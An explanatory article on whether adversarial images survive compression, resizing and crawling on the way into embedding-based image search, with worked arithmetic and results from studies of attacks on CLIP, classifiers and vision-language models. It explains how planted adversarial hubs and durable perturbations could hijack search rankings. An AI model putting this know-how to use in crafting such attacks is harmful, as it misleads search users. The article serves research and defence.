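# Whether adversarial images survive compression, resizing and web ingestion on the way to image search

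## What happens to an image between upload and the search index?

An adversarial image is a picture with small pixel changes computed to make a neural network misread it. A person usually notices nothing, or at most a faint grain. The best-known attacks target classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories such as "washer" or "hamster". Image search now depends on similar networks, so the same method could in principle push an advertisement into unrelated results or hide a photograph from people looking for it.

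Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio noted in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that in earlier work on neural networks, researchers assumed attackers could feed their pixels directly to the model. But on the web, a platform recompresses the picture, a crawler fetches some version of it, and other software shrinks and crops that version before any network processes it. Most steps in this ingestion pipeline change pixel values, and the attack exists only in those values.

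### Search by embedding

An image encoder is a network that maps a picture to a list of numbers, called its embedding. Some image encoders are paired with a text encoder that maps text into the same space, so that a photograph of a bicycle and the words "red bicycle" have similar embeddings. OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, describe how a search system uses these embeddings. The operator stores the embedding of every image in its collection, called the gallery, in a database. When a user submits text or a picture as a query, the system computes the query's embedding, measures its cosine similarity to every stored embedding and returns the k most similar images.

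Suppose embeddings had only two entries (real ones have hundreds). The query "red bicycle" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The gallery holds a photograph of a bicycle at (0.8, 0.6) and an advertisement for running shoes at (1, 0). For vectors of length one, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, so the bicycle scores 0.96 and ranks above the shoes, which score 0.60. Now the advertiser alters the shoe picture until its embedding moves to about (0.5, 0.87). The picture still shows shoes, but it scores 0.99 and ranks first. If recompression then moves the embedding part of the way back, to about (0.87, 0.5), the score drops to 0.92 and the bicycle ranks first again. The altered picture still scores higher than the original 0.60, but whether that helps the advertiser depends on how many other pictures in the gallery score above 0.92.

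The difference between the adversarial image and the original is called the perturbation. Attackers limit it with a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change they allow to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of three colour channels, so with a budget of 8, a red value of 200 may end up anywhere from 192 to 208. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments at 16 or below, because people see a perturbation of that size as slight noise, if they notice it at all. Zhang and colleagues also used 16.

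A change that small can still move an embedding a long way because an image has so many values to change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for encoders, has 150,528. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) follows earlier analysis in attributing the weakness to this high dimensionality. The attacker nudges each value in the direction that helps, and the nudges add up. Processing can therefore undermine the attack, because the effect depends on many tiny adjustments that compression is not designed to preserve.

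### Altering the query, or altering the index

An attacker can submit the altered picture as a query or place it in the index. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) built altered queries for privacy. Their method starts from a harmless "carrier" picture, such as a flower, and perturbs it until its embedding matches that of a different, private picture. The flower then retrieves what the private picture would have retrieved. A user could therefore check whether a sensitive or copyrighted photograph appears in an index without handing over the photograph. The researchers tested the method on standard retrieval benchmarks with convolutional networks.

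In an attack on the index, the attacker plants an altered picture in the gallery so that other people's queries return it. Zhang and colleagues studied adversarial hubs, which are indexed items perturbed to match many unrelated queries closely. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random queries, then optimised the picture's embedding toward that average. In a test with 5,000 gallery images and 25,000 captions as queries, a single hub was the top result for more than 21,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most frequent naturally occurring hub. The researchers injected their hubs into the gallery themselves, so the images did not pass through a social platform or crawler.

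Index-side attacks can also be designed to keep an image out of search results. Tolias and colleagues describe earlier work in which a perturbation makes a public picture's embedding unlike those of other pictures of the same object, so that content-based search no longer finds it.

A planted image usually goes through more processing than a query image. The user sends a query image directly to the search engine, sees the results at once, and can try again with another version. A planted image usually has to pass through a website and a crawler first, and its maker may wait a long time to learn whether it worked. But a planted image can reach strangers, while a query image mostly affects what the attacker sees. Planted images are therefore the more serious threat to a search engine, and the case where it matters most whether the adversarial effect survives processing.

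### One photograph on its way to the index

A shop might perturb a 3,000 by 2,000 pixel product photograph and upload it to a platform, hoping that a search engine will index it.

**Platform re-encoding.** The platform typically decodes the upload and writes a new file, often a smaller one. For a JPEG, it chooses a quality factor from 1 to 100, with lower values rounding the image data more coarsely. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), which deals with tools for spotting synthetic pictures, starts from the assumption that uploading compresses, resizes or otherwise distorts images. An attacker also cannot rely on the file staying the same after publication. The PyPI documentation for *img2dataset*, an open tool for downloading web images in bulk, explains how to discard files whose hash (a digital fingerprint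 of the exact bytes) no longer matches the one on record, and warns that some of the discarded files are good pictures that websites have "slightly changed".

Many sites keep several sizes of each picture so that phones don't have to download the largest. Google's image guidelines for site owners show how a page can offer them, using an example photograph in widths of 320, 480 and 800 pixels. If the platform in our case did the same, the shop's photograph would exist as files of roughly 320 by 213, 480 by 320 and 800 by 533 pixels, and the 3,000-pixel original might not be on the page. Each copy is reduced separately, so what remains of the perturbation differs from copy to copy.

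Search engines only partly document which copy of an image their crawlers fetch. Google says in its guidelines that it finds images through the "src" attribute of a page's image element. It recommends that sites always give a fallback address there, because some crawlers do not understand the list of alternatives. In the example, the fallback is the 800-pixel file. Sites can also submit a list of image addresses, including addresses on other domains. Google does not index images that a page loads through its style sheet, so it would not index a perturbed background image. Lumar's *Images*, a page by a vendor of website-analysis tools that summarises Google's question-and-answer sessions, adds that Google prefers the higher-resolution version where several exist. This claim is second-hand and undated, but if true it would favour the attacker, since the larger file has generally lost less of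 the perturbation.

Little is public about what happens after Google fetches an image. Its guidelines mention a thumbnail "generated at crawl time", which Google displays when a site has opted out of showing the full picture in results. They also state that Google identifies what a picture shows by combining computer vision with the page's content and the image's alt text (a written description supplied by the page). They do not state whether the computer vision runs on the fetched file or on the thumbnail, which encoder Google uses, or at what input size. The choice of file could matter a great deal for an adversarial perturbation, because making a thumbnail shrinks the image again and probably compresses it again. Without these details, an experimenter has to guess the outcome on Google or test the live engine.

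The open tool img2dataset is an example of a complete pipeline. By default, it shrinks every picture to fit a square of 256 by 256 pixels, fills the remaining space with white, and saves the result as a JPEG at quality 95. It re-encodes the file even when no resizing is necessary, unless the user switches that off. The shop's 800 by 533 file would become a strip of 256 by 171 pixels between two white bands. According to the documentation, users can also crop to a square, save as PNG, which is lossless, or keep the original bytes. The tool's PyPI page describes it as a way to build machine-learning datasets and reports that ten machines used it to download 5.8 billion images in a week. It is a reasonable stand-in for how a small team might build an index, but we can infer little from it about how Google or Microsoft build theirs.

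Software next decodes the file into a grid of pixel values. Google accepts BMP, GIF, JPEG, PNG, WebP, SVG and AVIF files, so an attacker can choose a lossless format such as PNG. This stops helping if a later step converts the file to JPEG, as img2dataset does by default.

**Resizing to the encoder's input.** An encoder takes images of a fixed or nearly fixed size, and the preparation code for open encoders is public. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has the settings file for one version of CLIP (*clip-vit-base-patch32 / preprocessor_config.json*). It specifies a resize to 224 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a weighted average of nearby old ones, and then a centre crop of 224 by 224. A copy of OpenAI's loading code, also on Hugging Face, resizes the image, crops it to the centre, converts it to three colour channels, converts it to numbers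 and normalises it, in that order.

The resize sets the shorter edge to 224 pixels. The shop's 800 by 533 file becomes 336 by 224, so each pixel the encoder receives represents between five and six pixels in the file. If the crawler had taken the 320-pixel copy, the software would have had to enlarge it slightly.

The centre crop then cuts 56 columns from each side of the 336 by 224 picture, which removes a third of the photograph and any part of the perturbation that lay there. A picture that came through img2dataset with default settings is already square, so the crop removes nothing. The encoder receives the whole photograph at about 224 by 149 pixels, with white bands above and below.

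Other software resizes and crops images differently. The *image preprocessing* documentation for OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, lists three modes: resizing by the shorter edge and then cropping the centre (the default), resizing by the longer edge and then cropping or padding, and "squash", which forces the picture into the target shape and may distort it. Hugging Face's *preprocessor config* for another encoder specifies squashing to 3,780 by 3,780 pixels, which would enlarge most web pictures. According to Keras' *clip image converter*, the deep-learning library's converter for CLIP crops to preserve proportions only if the user asks for it. So an attacker who knows that a system runs CLIP still does not know how an image will be resized or cropped before it reaches the model.

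The result of resizing an image can depend on the software used. Tolias and colleagues found that different implementations of bilinear interpolation, a common way of shrinking images, gave different embeddings for the same image. They traced the difference to fine detail in the high-resolution image, and adversarial perturbations also tend to be fine detail.

**Embedding.** Finally, the encoder maps the prepared pixels to a vector, which the system stores. From then on, ranking by embedding uses only that vector. The attack must therefore still work on the prepared pixels, however well it worked on the file the shop uploaded.

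### Counting what survives

Researchers report survival in several ways that are easy to confuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all attacked images that achieve the attacker's goal, measured either before or after processing. The survival rate is the share of images successful before processing that still succeed afterwards.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker perturbs 100 pictures and succeeds with each one that appears in the top ten results for a chosen query.

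| | Succeeds after processing | Fails after processing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Failed before | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The attack success rate (ASR) falls from 80% to 40% after processing, but the survival rate is 45%, because 36 of the 80 attacks that succeeded at first still succeed. The other four successes are pictures that failed at first and entered the top ten only after processing. This can happen because compression and resizing also move embeddings, and a picture just outside the top ten needs only a small shift in the right direction to enter it.

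Readers cannot calculate the survival rate from the two ASR figures alone. If ASR is 80% before and 40% after in a set of 100 images, between 20 and 40 of the 80 initial successes could have survived, which is a survival rate of 25% to 50%.

Much of the older literature uses the destruction rate instead, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced for classifiers. In the notation of Wu and colleagues it is

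$$R = \frac{\sum_i c(x_i)\,\bigl(1-c(x_i^{adv})\bigr)\,c\bigl(T(x_i^{adv})\bigr)}{\sum_i c(x_i)\,\bigl(1-c(x_i^{adv})\bigr)}$$

where $c$ equals 1 if the model classifies an image correctly and 0 if it does not, $x_i$ is the original, $x_i^{adv}$ the adversarial version, and $T$ the processing step. The denominator counts images that the model got right when clean and wrong when perturbed. The numerator counts those among them that the model gets right again after processing. If the attacker's only aim is a wrong answer, the survival rate is one minus the destruction rate.

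If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, the attack can fail without the formula counting the image as destroyed. For example, an image built to pass for an aeroplane may be classified as a teapot after compression, which is still wrong but not what the attacker wanted. Search has no correct class to return to, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold, commonly R@k, the share of queries for which the item in question appears among the top k results. Survival is then a matter of degree for a hub, which is built to match thousands of queries at once, because it may still appear for some of those queries and not for others.

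A classifier's overall accuracy on adversarial images can stay almost the same even when processing undoes some of the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, a classifier whose weights they knew. This is harsher than an upload, but the results can be counted the same way. For randomly chosen images with a one-step attack and a budget of 16, the classifier was right on 36.3% of the adversarial images before photographing and 36.4% after. The destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that photographing undid, was 12.5%. Accuracy barely changed because the classifier now misclassified other images that it had previously got right.

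### Why the clean images need processing too

Compression, resizing and cameras can cause a model to misread even unaltered images. If an experimenter processes only the adversarial images, some of the apparent survivors may be pictures the model would have misread anyway. Every survival figure should therefore be compared with the number of errors the model makes on the unaltered originals after the same processing.

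In one set of experiments, Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed clean and perturbed versions of 102 images per attack. They chose images that the classifier labeled correctly when clean and mislabeled with high confidence when perturbed. The table shows the share mislabeled after printing and photographing, calculated from their accuracy figures. The "fast" attack takes a single step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The iterative attacks take many small steps, and the least-likely-class version steers toward the category that the classifier rates least probable.

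| Attack and budget | Clean images misread | Adversarial images misread |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, ε = 16 | 18.2% | 94.9% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| Least-likely class, ε = 16 | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Least-likely class, ε = 2 | 7.8% | 6.9% |

In the first row, nearly all the attacks survived, though almost a fifth of the clean images failed without any attack. The last row is best read as showing no sign that the attack survived, because the 6.9% survival rate is slightly below the 7.8% of clean photographs that the classifier misread. With about 100 images, that difference amounts to one picture.

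Processing can also weaken both an attack and the model it targets. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* reports results for three detectors of synthetic images under attacks with budgets from 2 to 8. JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance on attacked images because it damaged the perturbations. As compression became stronger, the detectors' loss of accuracy on unattacked images eventually outweighed this benefit. The paper therefore compares processed adversarial fakes with processed real photographs, and finds that the detectors generally still misclassify the fakes.

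For search, the matching control is the shop's original photograph, sent through the same platform and the same resizing and ranked for the same query. Suppose that in the invented example, three of the 100 unperturbed pictures also reach the top ten after processing. The baseline for the attacker's 40% is then 3%, and compression alone could explain the four pictures that succeeded only after processing.

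## Why does JPEG compression erase some perturbations and spare others?

JPEG saves space by storing an image's broad shapes accurately and its fine texture roughly. Compression therefore tends to erase perturbations made of fine texture, while those made of broad, faint waves of light and dark can survive almost intact. The outcome also depends on the quality factor, the size of the perturbation and how the software treats colour.

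### What JPEG does to an image

Saving an image as a JPEG takes five main steps.

1. The software converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, called luminance, and two colour values, called chrominance.
2. It usually averages the colour values over squares of 2 by 2 pixels, so that four pixels share one pair of colour values. This setting has the name 4:2:0. The alternative, 4:4:4, keeps colour at full resolution.
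3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
4. It applies a cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values in a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the amount of one fixed wave pattern in the block. The patterns range from a flat tone (the lowest frequency) to something close to a chessboard (the highest).
5. It divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the image later, software multiplies that number by the step size again.

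The software then packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. Colour conversion and the cosine transform are reversible except for tiny errors, so nearly all the damage comes from colour averaging and rounding. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) describes rounding as the only step, apart from colour conversion, that removes information, but this is true only of files saved without colour averaging.

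Averaging removes any colour change that cancels out within a 2 by 2 square of pixels. If a perturbation raises a colour value by 4 in two of the pixels and lowers it by 4 in the other two, the average stays the same and the change is lost. If it raises the value by 4 in all four, the average rises by 4 and the change survives.

### How rounding treats a small change

The JPEG standard includes a sample table of luminance step sizes, which much software scales according to the quality factor. At quality 75, the step is 5 for one of the low-frequency patterns and 50 for the highest-frequency pattern. The same two steps are 10 and 99 at quality 50, and 2 and 20 at quality 90. Some programs use their own tables, so two files saved at quality 75 may have been compressed with different step sizes.

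The table below shows what happens when a perturbation adds 4 to a coefficient.

| Step size | Original coefficient | Original after JPEG | Perturbed coefficient | Perturbed after JPEG | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 23 | 0 | 27 | 50 | 50 |

In the top two rows, the coefficient starts at zero. With a step of 5, the software computes 4/5 = 0.8 and rounds it to 1, which becomes 5 on decoding. The change survives and grows from 4 to 5. With a step of 50, the software computes 4/50 = 0.08 and rounds it to 0, so the change disappears.

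The bottom two rows show that step size alone does not determine whether a perturbation survives. With a step of 5, the values 8 and 12 both round to 10, so the change disappears even though the step is small. With a step of 50, values below 25 round to 0 and values just above it round to 50. The original value of 23 therefore becomes 0 and the perturbed value of 27 becomes 50, so JPEG turns a change of 4 into a change of 50.

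These losses and gains would balance out if coefficients were spread evenly between the boundaries. With a step of 50, a change of 4 would cross a boundary 8% of the time and become a change of 50 each time it did, so the average change would still be 4. But ordinary photographs contain little fine detail, so most of their high-frequency coefficients lie close to zero, far from the boundary at 25, and small changes to them usually vanish. Photographs that were already JPEGs are even harder to perturb if the new compression uses the same step sizes and block positions, because their coefficients sit almost exactly on multiples of the steps. Any change of less than half a step then disappears, even at low frequencies.

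The perturbation budget limits changes to pixels, whereas JPEG rounds coefficients. On a grey image, an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the low-frequency coefficient by about 7 if the whole change matches that coefficient's pattern, which is enough to survive a rounding step of 5. The highest-frequency coefficient has to move by more than 25 from zero to survive a step of 50, which requires a budget of about 4, again with the whole change matching a single pattern.

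### A second compression

When a shop uploads a JPEG to a platform, the platform often compresses it again. If both compressions use the same step sizes and block positions, the second changes little, because the coefficients are already multiples of the step sizes. Small errors remain because software rounds the decoded pixels to whole numbers between passes.

Compressing the image again at a different quality rounds every coefficient again, which can erase a perturbation or preserve one that a single pass would have erased. For example, the low-frequency coefficient has a step of 5 at quality 75. If a perturbation moves it from 0 to 3, the first pass rounds the 3 up to 5. At quality 60 the step is 8, so a second pass rounds the 5 up to 8. A single pass at quality 60 would have rounded the original 3 down to 0.

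A second pass can also destroy a perturbation. If the perturbation moves the coefficient to 7, the first pass rounds it down to 5. At quality 40 the step is 13, and a second pass rounds 5 down to 0. A single pass at quality 40 would have rounded 7 up to 13. An attacker therefore cannot predict the result of two passes from the lower of the two quality factors. Cropping or resizing between the passes shifts the image against the 8 by 8 grid, so the second pass works on different blocks.

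Few studies have measured the effect of repeated compression. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) tested it at qualities 50, 75 and 90 on pictures of traffic signs, but with backdoor triggers, which are patterns that a model learns to respond to when its training is tampered with. An older trigger not adapted to compression remained highly vulnerable to the second pass. A trigger designed for compression worked more than 95% of the time when the second pass used quality 75 or higher and the attacker chose a suitably sparse mask of image regions. Adversarial perturbations have to work on an untampered model, so they may well be more fragile.

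### Attacks on CLIP depend on fine detail

Perturbations against CLIP usually aren't confined to low frequencies, where JPEG would pose little difficulty. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*. They gradually filtered the finer detail out of 1,000 photographs and measured how far each embedding moved. The embeddings of clean photographs and of photographs with random noise moved slowly, but those of adversarial images moved abruptly once the filter reached the middle and high frequencies, even when the perturbation budget was only 1.

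When the researchers restricted attacks to particular frequency bands, a low-frequency attack needed a budget of about 16 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did with a budget of 2, and it left visible wavy patterns. CLIP's embeddings respond more strongly to small changes in fine texture, so an attacker who wants the largest effect for the smallest visible change will naturally put the perturbation in the high frequencies, where JPEG also uses its largest quantization steps.

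Attackers therefore have to choose between stealth and durability. A low-frequency attack on CLIP is possible with a budget of 16, which is common in the research literature, but people are more likely to notice it. Nie and colleagues used a smooth filter, which removes high frequencies more thoroughly than JPEG does. JPEG can preserve a high-frequency coefficient that is large enough or close enough to a rounding boundary. Their results therefore explain the general tendency but don't predict how much of a given perturbation will survive at quality 75.

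### The early experiments on classifiers

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) ran one of the first systematic tests. They attacked OverFeat, a 2013 classifier whose weights they knew. They shrank and cropped each image in the ImageNet validation set to 221 by 221 pixels, then perturbed it with a one-step attack, which moves every pixel value up or down by the maximum allowed amount. They then compressed the result at JPEG quality 75. OverFeat classified 58% of the unaltered images correctly.

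| Perturbation budget | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

With a perturbation budget of 1, the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 35 percentage points, and compression restored 25 of them. With a budget of 10, the attack lowered accuracy by 49 points, and compression restored only 8. JPEG often reversed small perturbations but mostly failed against larger ones that were still barely visible. The figures probably understate how well compression worked on the small perturbations. It also lowered the classifier's confidence on clean images, so even removing the perturbation completely might not have brought accuracy back to 58%.

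Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reversed the small perturbations. The step sizes may explain it. If every pixel in a grey image moves up or down by the budget at random, each coefficient typically moves by about the budget too. With a budget of 1, that movement is well below 2.5, which is half the smallest luminance step at quality 75. With a budget of 10, it exceeds half the step for about a third of the 64 patterns, nearly all of them at low frequencies. This is only a rough guide because a one-step perturbation is not random, but it fits the results.

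The researchers also tested whether JPEG helps just by adding noise. For each adversarial image with a budget of 1, they took the pixel changes that compression had made, shuffled them to random positions, and added them to the uncompressed image. Accuracy was 23% on the adversarial images alone, 48% after real compression, and 7% with the shuffled changes. The shuffled changes were the same size as JPEG's, so the benefit came from where JPEG changed the pixels.

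A newer experiment, in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025), shows the same effect in the perturbation itself, using images perturbed to spoil the training of image generators. The attacker had raised or lowered most pixel values by nearly the maximum the budget allowed, so a chart of the changes had two peaks. After compression at quality 25, the chart had a single bell-shaped peak around the middle. The compressed images still differed from the originals, but mostly through random-looking error instead of the attacker's pattern.

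Aydemir and colleagues compared JPEG with JPEG2000, a later format that uses wavelets and does not cut the image into blocks. They perturbed 1,000 images to fool Inception v3, then compressed them in both formats until the distortion matched. Neither format was consistently better. At one intermediate level, JPEG2000 raised accuracy under a one-step attack with a perturbation budget of 5 to 57.7%, compared with 49.9% for JPEG, but JPEG did slightly better with a budget of 10. At maximum compression JPEG2000 did better in every comparison, but the test was uneven because the JPEG2000 files were about 5 kilobytes and the JPEG files were 9 to 11.5.

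Their results also show that the method of attack matters. An iterative attack with a middling budget of 15 cut the classifier's accuracy to 1.6% on uncompressed images, and JPEG raised it to 45.2%. Against a one-step attack with a budget of 20, JPEG raised accuracy only from 26.6% to 31.7%. Iterative attacks fit the perturbation closely to the pixels the model receives, and small disturbances can spoil that fit. Kurakin and colleagues also found that iterative attacks survived less well than one-step attacks when they photographed printed images.

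Extreme compression can remove perturbations that are not concentrated at the highest frequencies. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tested three attacks on face recognition, one of them computed with CLIP, on face images compressed to 512 or 1,024 bytes. It measured the gap that each attack still caused in the cosine similarity of face embeddings. At 1,024 bytes, with JPEG 2000 and a budget of about 15, the CLIP perturbation left a gap of 0.021, while a perturbation that lay partly in the middle frequencies left 0.116. Few images on the web are close to that small, so these figures are closer to a lower limit on survival than to a forecast for ordinary uploads.

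### The part played by colour

Research on a different kind of optimised image suggests that colour averaging can matter more than the quality factor. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026) froze a small vision-language model, attached a 256 by 256 picture to each text question, and adjusted the picture's pixels until the model did better on tasks such as school mathematics. The finished picture holds a learned signal that people cannot read.

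The researchers then compressed the pictures and measured the change in average accuracy over five tasks, in percentage points. They tested JPEG with and without colour averaging, and colour averaging on its own, saved losslessly.

| Processing | Qwen3.5-0.8B | LFM2-VL-1.6B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 95, averaged colour | −5.2 | −4.2 | −34.0 |
| Colour averaging alone | −4.3 | −4.5 | −33.9 |
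| Quality 95, full colour | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Quality 75, averaged colour | −15.2 | −7.4 | −34.3 |
| Quality 75, full colour | +0.4 | 0.0 | −2.1 |

At quality 95, colour averaging causes almost all of the accuracy loss. It lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's average accuracy from 44.1% to about 10%, not far above the model's score with no image. At quality 75, averaging alone explains less of the loss. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, rounding alone did not reduce accuracy and averaging alone reduced it by 4.3 points, but together they reduced it by 15.2.

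These pictures are not attacks, and nobody limited their changes to keep them invisible, so the sizes of their losses should not be applied to attacks. Three quarters of the pixel values changed by more than 8, and changes that large are more likely to survive rounding. An attack with a budget of 8 or less would probably lose more to rounding than these pictures did.

An optimised image can store much of its signal in fine colour detail, and models differ greatly in how much they depend on that detail. Attackers usually perturb all three colour channels, so part of an adversarial perturbation may also lie in fine colour detail. If so, the quality factor alone does not fully describe a compression test. According to Chudoba and colleagues, colour averaging is the default in PIL, a common Python image library, and in libjpeg, a standard JPEG library. An attacker can save a file with full colour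 detail, but this helps only until someone else's software re-encodes it with the default.

### Attack strength at different quality factors

Recent experiments have measured attack strength at different JPEG quality factors, though mostly on systems other than search. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested classifiers against an iterative attack. Against ResNet50, a convolutional network, the attack worked well only at the two highest quality settings, 75 and 95. Lower settings weakened it, but compression at quality 5 also severely reduced another classifier's accuracy on clean images. No setting gave much protection when the attacker included JPEG compression in the optimisation of the perturbation.

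*DRIFT* (2026) found a similar decline with a different target, a model that controls a robot. The attack places an adversarial patch in the model's view, and the researchers compressed the camera images at qualities from 95 down to 10. At qualities of about 50 to 60 and below, attack success fell to between 0 and 12% on three of four groups of tasks. The robot still completed 71 to 100% of its tasks without the patch, so compression weakened the attack without disabling the robot.

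JPEG compression barely weakens some other attacks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) used models the attacker could access to perturb images, then tested the images on OpenAI's chat models. At JPEG qualities 70, 80 and 90, the attack succeeded 92%, 90% and 96% of the time on GPT-5, and 92%, 94% and 90% of the time on GPT-4o. The test used only 50 images, so each image accounts for two percentage points and the differences between quality levels mean little. The paper suggests that the perturbations do not rely exclusively on high frequencies. They still rely on fine detail to some extent, because averaging neighbouring pixels cut success to 56% on GPT-5 and 62% on GPT-4o.

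*Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) reports similar durability for perturbations that stop a model from working out where a photograph was taken. On InternVL 3.0 72B, an open vision-language model, protection was nearly the same at JPEG quality 75 as at 95, and declined only slightly at 50. However, both papers measure a chat model's answers. A wrong description can remain wrong after the embedding has moved partway back toward its original position, while a small loss of similarity can drop an image out of the top search results.

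The closest evidence for current image encoders of the kind used in search comes from *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), which tested only one JPEG quality factor, 75. The researchers started with a blank white image and changed one colour value at a time, keeping each change that brought the embedding closer to a chosen target. The resulting images look like white squares with a few coloured dots. Less than 1% of the values differ from the blank image, but the encoder often ranked the chosen target first among 1,000. The researchers then compressed the images for 64 targets in each setting.

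| Encoder and target | Target ranked first before JPEG | Target ranked first after JPEG | Median rank after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, object names | 93.8% | 14.1% | 23 |
| OpenCLIP, photo captions | 82.8% | 3.1% | 121 |
| DINOv3, average embedding of an object class | 82.8% | 0% | 238 |

Isolated dots suffer severe losses under JPEG, but they are especially easy to erase. If a dot changes a single pixel's blue value from 255 to 0, the pixel's luminance falls by only 29, because blue contributes little to brightness. The cosine transform spreads that change over the block's coefficients, altering each by 7 or less. At quality 75, most of these changes round to zero, and averaging colour across neighbouring pixels dilutes the dot's remaining colour change. A perturbation spread over a whole photograph would have more ways to survive.

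JPEG only partly removed the effect on OpenCLIP. For object names, the average similarity to the target fell from 0.34 to 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for a blank white image. Roughly a third of the gain over the blank image remained, which was too little to keep most targets in first place. Gupta and colleagues ranked 1,000 targets for each image, whereas a search engine ranks images for each query, so these ranks do not convert directly into positions on a results page.

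## What do resizing, thumbnailing and cropping do to a perturbation?

Resizing replaces an image's pixels, whereas JPEG compression rounds the image's detail but keeps its dimensions. When software shrinks a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, each new pixel replaces sixteen old ones, so the encoder never receives the sixteen values the attacker adjusted. How much of the perturbation survives depends mainly on whether the changes to neighbouring pixels go in the same direction and on how the software combines them.

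### Averaging, then sampling

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, describe downscaling as two operations. The software smooths the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, then keeps the smoothed values at regular intervals and discards the rest. For a single row of pixels, the result is

$$d_p = \sum_u w(p\beta - u)\, s_u$$

where $s_u$ is pixel $u$ of the original row, $d_p$ is pixel $p$ of the reduced row, and $\beta$ is the reduction ratio, which is 4 in the example above. The function $w$, called the kernel, gives the weight of each old pixel according to its distance from the sampling point.

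The simplest kernel gives every pixel in a block the same weight. Suppose an attacker raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8, like the squares of a chessboard, and the software then halves the image by averaging blocks of 2 by 2. Every block contains two raised and two lowered pixels, so the average change is

$$\frac{8 - 8 - 8 + 8}{4} = 0$$

and the perturbation disappears completely.

Sampling without averaging can instead turn the chessboard into an even change in brightness. If the software keeps only the top-left pixel of each block, it may pick only raised pixels, which brightens the whole picture by 8. If the blocks start one column further to the right, it picks only lowered pixels and the picture darkens by 8. This is aliasing, in which a fine pattern sampled too sparsely turns into a coarser one. The usual way to suppress it is to average before sampling.

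Most perturbations are less regular than a chessboard. If each pixel moves up or down by 8 independently and at random, averaging a block of pixels only partly cancels the changes. The typical size of the average of $n$ such changes shrinks with the square root of $n$, so 8 becomes 8/√16 = 2 for a 4 by 4 block and 1 for an 8 by 8 block. An optimised perturbation isn't random, but this calculation is a fair first guess if the attacker ignored resizing, because neighbouring changes will then often have opposite signs.

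A leftover change of 2 can still matter, since Nie and colleagues disrupted CLIP with a high-frequency attack of that size. But they optimised that attack for the pixels they gave the encoder. The change left after averaging is just the part that did not cancel out, which the attacker did not choose.

Smooth changes survive almost intact because neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. The table shows how averaging 4 by 4 blocks of pixels affects a wave of light and dark stripes that raises and lowers pixel values by up to 8.

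| Width of one full wave in the file | Largest change after averaging | Width of one full wave afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8.0 | 16 pixels |
| 16 pixels | 7.2 | 4 pixels |
| 8 pixels | 5.2 | 2 pixels |
| 4 pixels | 0 | none left |

The last column matters for encoders that respond strongly to fine texture. A wave 16 pixels wide is fairly smooth in the uploaded file but only 4 pixels wide when it reaches the encoder. An attacker with a large file can therefore use frequencies that survive averaging and still give the encoder fine detail. If the attacker changes all the pixels in each 4 by 4 square by the same amount, fourfold averaging preserves the change completely, provided the squares line up with the averaging blocks. If they are off by two pixels in each direction, every new pixel mixes parts of four squares, and with random signs the typical change falls from 8 to 4. The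 method works only if the attacker can predict the final size and alignment.

### Why the same file comes out differently

Software libraries use different kernels, sometimes under the same name. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three common libraries, OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and the image functions of TensorFlow 1.14. The bilinear kernel in OpenCV and TensorFlow was 2 pixels wide at every reduction ratio, but Pillow's widened as the ratio increased. These versions date from about 2019, and later ones may behave differently.

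The next table shows how those kernels change the random perturbation of plus or minus 8 when the image is reduced fourfold. The last column is calculated assuming that the sampling point falls in the middle of each block, except for nearest neighbour, which copies a single pixel.

| Method | Old pixels used for each new one | Typical change left |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 8 |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 4 |
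| Area (plain averaging of the block) | 16 | 2 |
| Bicubic, Pillow | 256 | 1.6 |
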